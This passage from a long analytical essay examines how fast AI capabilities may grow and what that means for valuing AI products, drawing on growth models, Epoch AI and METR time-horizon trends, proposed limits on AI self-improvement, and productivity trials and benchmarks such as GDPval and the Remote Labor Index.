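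AI Impacts was unconvinced by the feedback argument because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough to dominate the world. It said quantitative models suggesting very fast growth would strengthen the argument. Such models now exist, but their inputs are still largely guesses. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period at about 20%, and neither outcome would require a single large step.

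In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson had made the general point that continuous progress can still be fast. In that framework, AI capabilities rise continuously with more computing power and better algorithms. Davidson still expected it to take only about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them, with clearly superhuman AI less than a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. A three-year transition would fit within the detailed forecast period of a ten-year DCF.

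### What could slow the loop

The equation allows AI to do all research, at any speed. Suppose instead that a research project takes people 100 days, and that AI can do 90 days' worth of the work. AI that works ten times as fast as people cuts the project to 19 days. AI that works a hundred times as fast cuts it to 10.9 days, and no AI can cut it below 10, because people still have to do the rest. Speeding up research more than tenfold would require AI to do some of that remaining work.

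*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to the whole economy. If tasks can't easily replace one another, growth depends on the essential tasks that are hardest to improve. Growth could stay steady even if AI took over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, indefinitely. Everything AI does would become abundant and cheap, and the economy would spend a larger share of its income on everything else. The model can also produce two kinds of explosive growth. In one, output becomes infinite on a definite date, like the software that reaches its limit in month 60. In the other, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite on every date.

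Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this sort to American history in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their projection, growth accelerates over the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. If that is right, a valuer could keep using ordinary growth rates for the economy as a whole and be only slightly wrong for decades. The result depends on past automation being a good guide to AI. Davidson's three-year transition would require AI to take over tasks much faster than machines have before.

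Software engineering provides an early test of whether AI progress will be gradual or abrupt. Commenting on Anthropic's chart of the automation of its own work, Narayanan recalls that many people predicted software output would explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and they ship software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. The precedent is useful, but it comes from teams in which people still decided what to build, and Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, would be different.

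Computing power could be a tighter limit than human labour, because AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips. If thinking can't replace experiments, research effort stops growing once every chip is busy, however clever the AI becomes. Progress would then depend on the supply of chips. If that supply doubled every year and *q* were 1.5, the software would eventually improve at a steady one and a half doublings a year. This would help investors forecast progress, because they can count the data centres under construction.

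Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Researchers' work and computing power can replace each other in their basic model, but not in a second model that allows for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems. So the answer seems to depend on how often an experiment on a small AI model shows what would happen in a large one. If it usually does, AI researchers can get around a shortage of chips by designing better small experiments.

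Time can also limit progress, because some training runs take weeks or months and a company can't always split them up. Suppose each doubling in the faster case takes 20% less time than the last, but never less than three months. The first seven doublings take about 47 months, and the software then doubles every three months indefinitely. This steady progress would pass the forecasting test for a stable period, but it would fail the payback test because a product that lasts for two doublings would have only six months to earn back its cost.

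Some limits on AI research would therefore bring more stability than others. If the need for human work slows both research and the rest of the economy, existing products and business models could last for decades. A shortage of chips or a minimum training time would make progress more regular, but progress might still be too fast for most products to earn back their costs.

### Nordhaus's search for a singularity

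If an explosion were close, some signs of it might already appear in economic statistics. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015. His tests are based on two ways that fast-improving information technology could come to dominate the economy.

One way growth can explode is through demand, but only if people respond to falling prices strongly enough for the fast-improving sector to take over most spending. Suppose the price of computing halves. If people then buy only 41% more of it, they spend 29% less on it than before, and computing becomes a smaller part of the economy even as it improves. If they buy 183% more, they spend 41% more on it, and its share grows. Similarly, better and cheaper models raise an AI company's revenue only if customers respond by using much more AI.

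The other way is through production, if computers and machines can increasingly do what workers do. Owners of capital would then receive a growing share of national income, eventually close to all of it. Capital would grow faster than output, information technology would make up more of that capital, and productivity growth would speed up.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth, in particular, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income had risen, but so slowly that it would take on the order of a century to reach the level he associated with a singularity. That would allow a very long stable period, but his data predate modern language models, and economic statistics change slowly. In Christiano's scenario, the tests would turn positive while there was still time to react, but in Yudkowsky's they might never turn positive.

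An intelligence explosion would probably be visible inside AI companies before it appeared in national accounts. Chan and colleagues want companies to track several measures, including the number of human researchers and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. This share is close to Nordhaus's capital share, but applied only to research. If it rose towards 100% while progress sped up, AI would be taking over the work of improving AI. But Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might report such figures confidentially to governments, so ordinary shareholders might never see them.

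### Slowing the loop on purpose

Companies and governments could also try to set the pace of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast", he added. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined legislation that includes a limit on how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to help build future models. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this wait.

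The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

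The six-week delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on the whole field. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues while the training run is delayed, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. A shareholder might still care more about the six weeks, because a rival could use them to take Anthropic's customers.

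The waiting periods have larger effects. If companies applied the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. These delays are shorter than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for, because researchers can keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

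A waiting period changes the feedback equation more than these estimates suggest. Without one, better software immediately improves research, and if *q* is above one, infinitely many doublings happen before a fixed date. With a 60-day wait, the AI doing the research is always at least 60 days old. Its abilities are finite, so it can make only finite progress in the next 60 days, and total progress stays finite at every date. The growth rate still rises without limit, so the wait turns the more extreme of Aghion, Jones and Jones's two explosions into the milder one. Even then, doublings can come so fast that no product has time to pay for itself.

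The proposal also might not make progress easier to forecast. A fixed wait would give customers and investors some notice, but Amodei wants a qualified agency to be able to lengthen it substantially, and the government to be able to block releases and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland sees more promise in limiting the computing power that companies can use for AI research. If chips are the bottleneck, a published limit would make progress more regular as well as slower. A power to block individual models would instead create the kind of all-or-nothing risk that Damodaran compared to a regulator rejecting a drug, and investors would have to estimate the odds of a block without a record of past decisions.

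## Measured AI capabilities: steady trends and breaks

An investor may not be able to predict what a government will block. But researchers have scored AI models on tests for years, so anyone can check whether each period's gains matched what earlier gains suggested.

### Eight curves and four measures

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, an April 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, is a check of this kind that uses four measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so that every doubling counts as an equal step. Epoch built the other two measures, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that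 allows a model five attempts and no outside tools.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Constant before and after the bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Rises, but more and more slowly |
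| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises with a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by a growing amount each year |
| Hyperbola | Becomes infinite on a definite date |

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the earlier AI models only, predicted the scores of later ones and recorded the error. They then added one more model to the earlier group and repeated the process until the data ran out. They measured errors at several distances, from the next release to a year ahead, and chose six months ahead as the main one.

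ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had all sped up compared with a single straight line through the data since 2023. Two separate lines gave the best forecasts overall, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases of three large companies, or the best score available on each day. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves forecast nearly as well, so the study gives no precise growth rate.

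Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. This may be because companies didn't train their models for a test with so few attempts and no tools. The scores may also be too limited to reveal a real break, since they cover only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model's successful attempts.

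For most of this period, an investor could have made a decent six-month forecast by extending the trend line, except at the break. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, then jumps by 5 points and rises by 25 points a year from there. AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress, so this one counts as only half a year. But a year after the break, the old line is 20 points too low, which is two years of earlier progress, and after two years it is 35 points too low. Most of the error comes from the new slope, which a measure of the jump alone leaves out.

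The old trend line showed no sign of the new one, and nobody could estimate where the new line would start or how steep it would be until reasoning models existed. Epoch AI chose to split the data this way after it knew that reasoning models mattered. The cause of the break is still unclear because, within a few months, companies let models compute for longer before answering, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning.

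One break also gives a very imprecise estimate of the hazard rate. If breaks arrive at random at a constant average rate, a single break in a little over three years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with rates from less than one per century to more than three every two years. A business with a hazard rate in that range could be worth almost anything from a few months' income to its value with no break.

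### METR's time horizons

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models try the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates gives the doubling time.

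*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that task horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the newer pace, horizons grow tenfold a year, up from a little more than threefold.

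The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed it to the growth of reinforcement learning and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizeable share of companies' computing budgets. Companies can multiply that share quickly only while it is small. No such slowdown had appeared by November. Still, an investor who extends the current trend for five years is assuming that whatever caused the faster pace can continue that long.

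Horizons are hard to measure precisely. In a March note, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and found that the choice of tasks often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In an earlier note, METR (2026) acknowledged that people had completed timed runs of only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the other times were estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

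*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time is much more certain than the time horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks that nobody finished. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than typical skilled people by as much as individuals differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

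If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR assumed, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, but the doubling time stays the same. For a horizon of 27 hours, an error of that size in either direction gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it shifts the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months. An error in the doubling time matters more in the long run. If the doubling time is 10% too long or too short, horizons grow by a factor of between about 8 and 13 in one year, and between about 550 and 2,200 in three years.

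ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for one possible error that could change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, they would have finished sooner than typical testers would, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. Horizons would then have grown faster than the chart shows.

Some critics suspect that METR's method produces the straight line. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes its S-shaped curve, a new model that solves even one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend, partly because developers are trying to improve on exactly these tasks. According to a reply, many other curves also produce exponential growth in horizons. That seems right, but it doesn't address the objection that developers are targeting these tasks.

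A more serious problem for a long-term valuation is that the past data are consistent with very different futures. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to METR's data. The curves matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. The doubling in speed mentioned earlier is their estimate for well-specified tasks, compared with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

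The public evidence is mostly Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

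This spread matters a great deal to sellers of AI products. Suppose a product needs 18 months to earn back its cost, and a rival can displace it once AI has advanced as much as it would in 24 months at the earlier pace.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier | Life of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 22 months |
| All developers | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 13 months |
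| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 8 months |

The product makes money only if the pace of AI progress has risen by less than a third. METR's main estimate of the increase is well above a third, but its lowest estimate is not.

Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative because, it said, this information could speed up other developers. Even to those who saw it, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's own contribution to research caused about 80% of the current speed-up, which would be the feedback that growth models describe.

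The chart also leaves room for dispute over whether Anthropic's progress jumped once or its slope doubled. If it jumped once, the older forecast of later gains still holds from a higher starting point. If the slope doubled, products now become obsolete in half the time for as long as the new slope lasts. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show only a single step, at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family. He thinks the internal models, whose scores METR was allowed to plot, rule out a single step.

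An intermediate reading comes from dprkay (2026), who in *dprkay's Shortform* had an AI model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits the data quite well. The refit leaves out Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models, and with so few points, such choices can determine the result. If the refit is right, the product in the table lasts about 15 months after the jump and still doesn't earn back its cost. Shareholders with access only to released models would have had less reason to think the slope had changed at all.

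### Capability has no natural scale

Both the "jump" and the "slope" depend on the vertical axis. Suppose models' time horizon is one hour in the first year, two hours in the second, four in the third and sixteen in the fourth. If the axis measures doublings, the last step equals two years of earlier progress, because the horizon doubled twice instead of once. If it measures hours, the same step equals six years of progress at the previous year's pace, because the horizon grew by twelve hours instead of two.

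*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes this objection. A higher score may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. A ten-point gain near the bottom of a test may not represent the same improvement as one near the top, and averaging many tests doesn't fix that.

The mathematics behind the maths index in Epoch AI's study makes the difficulty plain. The index gives each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*, and sets:

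chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Now define a new ability *A* = e^*θ* and a new difficulty *B* = e^*b*. The formula becomes *A*^*a* / (*A*^*a* + *B*^*a*), which predicts exactly the same chance for every model on every question. If *θ* rises in a straight line, *A* rises exponentially. No test result can tell an analyst which of the two is the real ability. Epoch also chose the size of a point, by setting one older model at 130 and a newer one at 150.

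A tenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. The paper found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the ability of successive models grew steadily, their time horizons would rise quickly through that range, and the chart would show a burst of progress even though ability hadn't improved any faster.

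This can't fully explain the break around reasoning models, because ECI and the mathematics index, which don't use human time, show it too. A smooth change of scale can turn a straight line into an exponential curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp bend, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims that progress is "linear" or "exponential" than against a claim that its pace changed abruptly. However, a sharp bend and a tight curve are hard to tell apart in noisy scores from a few dozen models.

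If a rival took nine months to match a product's score, the gap is nine months however the capability axis is scaled. The payback test for a stable period uses this kind of fact. Past gaps between a leading model and its imitators can therefore inform a hazard rate without a theory of what a point of capability means, but forecasting how those gaps will change still requires such a theory.

### What a buyer pays for

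A business considering the bookkeeping tool cares how much it would save after paying for the tool's mistakes, not how the tool scores on an index. Suppose a clerk costs $5 per invoice, the tool costs $1, and each of the tool's mistakes costs $100 to fix. If the tool gets 5% of invoices wrong, it costs an average of $6 per invoice including mistakes, so the business keeps the clerk. If it gets 3% wrong, it costs $4, and the business could save money by replacing the clerk. An improvement from 95% to 97% accuracy would barely show on a chart, but it would make the tool worth buying for every business with these costs.

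Small gains matter even more when a job has many steps. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure spoils the job, the job succeeds 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 95% of the time.

Steady progress in capability can therefore produce a jump in revenue, and the more alike the buyers are, the more sudden the jump. If the cost of a mistake is spread evenly across businesses from nothing to $400, the tool suits 20% of them at a 5% error rate, 33% at 3% and all of them at 1%, so sales grow gradually. An investor trying to predict when a market will open would do better to study the spread of buyers' costs than the benchmark.

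A horizon at 50% success is also a poor guide to what a buyer can safely hand over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter. If that ratio still holds, a 27-hour horizon at 50% becomes about 5.4 hours at 80%, and the same formula gives only about 8 minutes at 99%, a figure nobody has measured. METR (2026) warned in January that its formula has too few parameters to fit high success rates separately, so a model that gets better at very long tasks can appear to get worse at 80% reliability.

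Data from real work suggest that AI's time horizons are much shorter there than benchmark-based estimates imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies to calculate horizons of about 16 minutes and 9 minutes at 80% success. Estimates for the same models based on ECI and METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. This is more worrying for forecasters, because the trend would still be usable if the gap were constant. But staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

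Models are further behind on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Such tasks are too few to show a trend. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

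*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* proposes tracking usage, economic impact and what people will pay instead, but notes that these are slower to appear and harder to measure. Revenue has a true zero and a unit that investors understand, but it can also make progress look more or less steady than it is. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. This acceleration could reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

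If one company has revenue of $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $10 million and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. An investor would be wrong to read this acceleration as a break in AI progress, or to assume from the smooth total that the faster company could keep growing tenfold.

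### Jumps in other technologies

AI has had only one or two breaks to study, but the history of other technologies might supply a base rate. The count of around five large jumps mentioned earlier came from an unfinished search. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* later covered 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the height reached by man-made objects. It found 88 jumps, across 20 of the trends, that each equaled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Thirty-nine of those jumps equaled more than a century of progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that clearly and abruptly added more than a century of progress to at least one trend.

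Altitude records compiled by AI Impacts (2015) show that the size of a discontinuity, measured in years of progress at the previous rate, depends on how fast the record was already rising. The V-2 rocket roughly doubled the record height in 1942, which counted as 120 years of progress. Pellets launched into space in 1957 raised the record nearly 5,000-fold but counted as only 35 years, because the record had been rising much faster just beforehand. By the same logic, AI's steep recent trend makes it harder for any future advance to qualify as a large discontinuity, however much it disrupts the market.

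An investor can't take a hazard rate directly from the investigation. If the 38 trends had each covered a hundred years, 88 jumps would come to about 2.3% per trend per year, but the real periods varied widely. The researchers also mostly chose cases that already looked discontinuous, so a typical technology probably has fewer large jumps. On the other hand, the count leaves out jumps worth less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so it would exclude two years of progress made in one, which is roughly what METR estimates for Anthropic.

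## Trials of what AI products are worth, and how soon the results go out of date

A business considering an AI tool could run a trial instead of relying on capability charts. It would let its staff use the tool for some jobs, forbid it for others and compare the results. But a careful trial takes months, and the seller may have replaced the tool by the time it ends.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

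*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial of this kind, which METR ran in the first half of 2025. The 16 programmers worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve, and had an average of five years' experience on them.

The programmers listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. Each job was randomly assigned, by a simulated coin flip, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

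Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

Earlier studies had found large gains, but some of them used artificial exercises, such as writing a basic web server. Others counted lines of code or finished changes, and AI can raise those numbers without getting more work done. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by defining each real task before randomly assigning it, then measuring how long it took.

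The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been tiny. People who know a project that well may also have less to gain from AI than newcomers. The researchers warned that AI could still be useful elsewhere, and that later models might speed up these same programmers. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the models had improved so much since February that a slowdown was much harder to believe in.

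### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. On 24 February 2026, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in time, so AI may have slowed either group down.

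These figures are too imprecise to be of much use to an employer. If a programmer costs $15,000 a month, a 4% saving is worth $600 a month, but the interval for the new programmers runs from a saving of $2,250 to a loss of $1,350.

The larger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take a person twenty.

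Suppose a programmer has 100 jobs of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 23%. If the programmer keeps 30 of those 40 jobs out of the trial, the measured saving is only 11%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Time became harder to record because some programmers had several AI agents working at once. If two agents each spent an hour on different jobs at the same time, a programmer might log two hours for what took one. METR estimated an overall speedup of about 6%. It thinks the true speedup was probably larger, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the programmer, and an overall speedup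 of 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour high speedups.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", and METR is working on new designs. Shorter, more intense and better-paid sessions might persuade people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but would make the trial less realistic. METR could also randomize once per person, so that each programmer uses AI for every task or for none. Programmers would then be less selective about tasks, but the design would drive away more AI enthusiasts and make small effects harder to detect. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of how people work with AI, and tests of AI agents working alone.

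The refusals are some evidence of demand, since these programmers gave up money so they could keep using AI. Customers can like a tool enough to pay for it even if they misjudge how much time it saves, as METR's first participants did. But employers who pay for the tool may eventually check whether it saves time.

### Scoring AI against paid work

Researchers can avoid the problem of unwilling participants by comparing AI's output with work that professionals have already done. Two prominent tests that do this are OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which is from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI.

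| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tasks | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average, from their own work | Mostly freelancers, who sell the researchers their past projects |
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations; human graders score 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Who grades | Professionals in the same occupation, who aren't told which work is AI's | Trained evaluators, three per project |
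| What counts as success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| First top score | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The first top scores came out about a month apart. On 25 September 2025, Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported the 47.6% score for Claude Opus 4.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5 a close second. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 completed only four of the 240 projects.

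The gap arises largely because the tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval tasks involve producing documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and each request includes all the necessary context. The index includes animated videos, architectural plans and 3D models, and one wrong dimension can make a good-looking design useless. A buyer would therefore learn little from either score without knowing how closely the tasks resemble their own.

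Both tests also leave out much of what a job involves. GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to colleagues, and the index excludes work with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

### From six projects to ninety-nine

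On 16 June 2026, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported that the best score on the Remote Labor Index had barely moved since its launch. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who helped develop the index, advised companies to base decisions on existing proof instead of projections. Twenty days later, Import AI (2026) reported that the best score had reached 16.1%.

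| Date | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% (first published as 16.1%) |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The autumn score comes from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm. The latest score comes from Anthropic's own comparisons, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026).

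Over the whole period, the leading score doubled about every three months. But it rose from six projects to ten in the first eight months, then to about 99 in the next five. Someone in June who extended the trend of those first eight months would have expected about 14 completed projects by November. Sehwag's advice was reasonable, but a company that used it in June to rule out AI for a year would have made a bad mistake.

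The jump in July came from both better models and a new test set-up. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up, which included more than 30 professional programs and allowed up to 24 hours per project. A second AI agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for improvement. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Because the models and the set-up changed together, the scores can't show how much each contributed.

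US export controls also interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元. Counting the remaining 22 projects as failures would have given Fable 5 a score of 14.6%, still far ahead of every earlier model.

Another of the index's measures had given some warning before July. Evaluators judge which of two AI agents came closer to completing a project, and the index's developers turn those judgments into a rating like a chess player's. Newer models were steadily overtaking older ones on this rating while almost all of them still failed. The main score counts only whole projects that pass, so steady improvement can raise it suddenly when many projects start to pass at once. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly broad, continuous gains, based on more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced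 workers of over 6,000 text-based tasks.

GDPval scores rose too, and the top model reached roughly 74% in later results. The test may now be falling out of use. The table of professional work in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has scores from several other tests but none from GDPval. When a company changes tests, buyers can no longer compare its new model directly with old results.

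### Trial length and release dates

METR's first trial took about five months from the first jobs to publication, and its second took more than six, not counting the time needed to design them. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives version dates of 7 August 2025 for GPT-5 and 11 December 2025 for GPT-5.2, just over four months apart. If a six-month trial of GPT-5 had begun on its version date, the results would have come out in February 2026, nearly two months after the version date of GPT-5.2. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would roughly triple during such a trial.

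METR partly avoided this problem by letting programmers use the latest tools throughout. As a result, its second trial measured a changing mixture of products, and buyers could not work out the value of any one of them from it. Between December and February alone, METR reported time horizons for five recent models from three companies.

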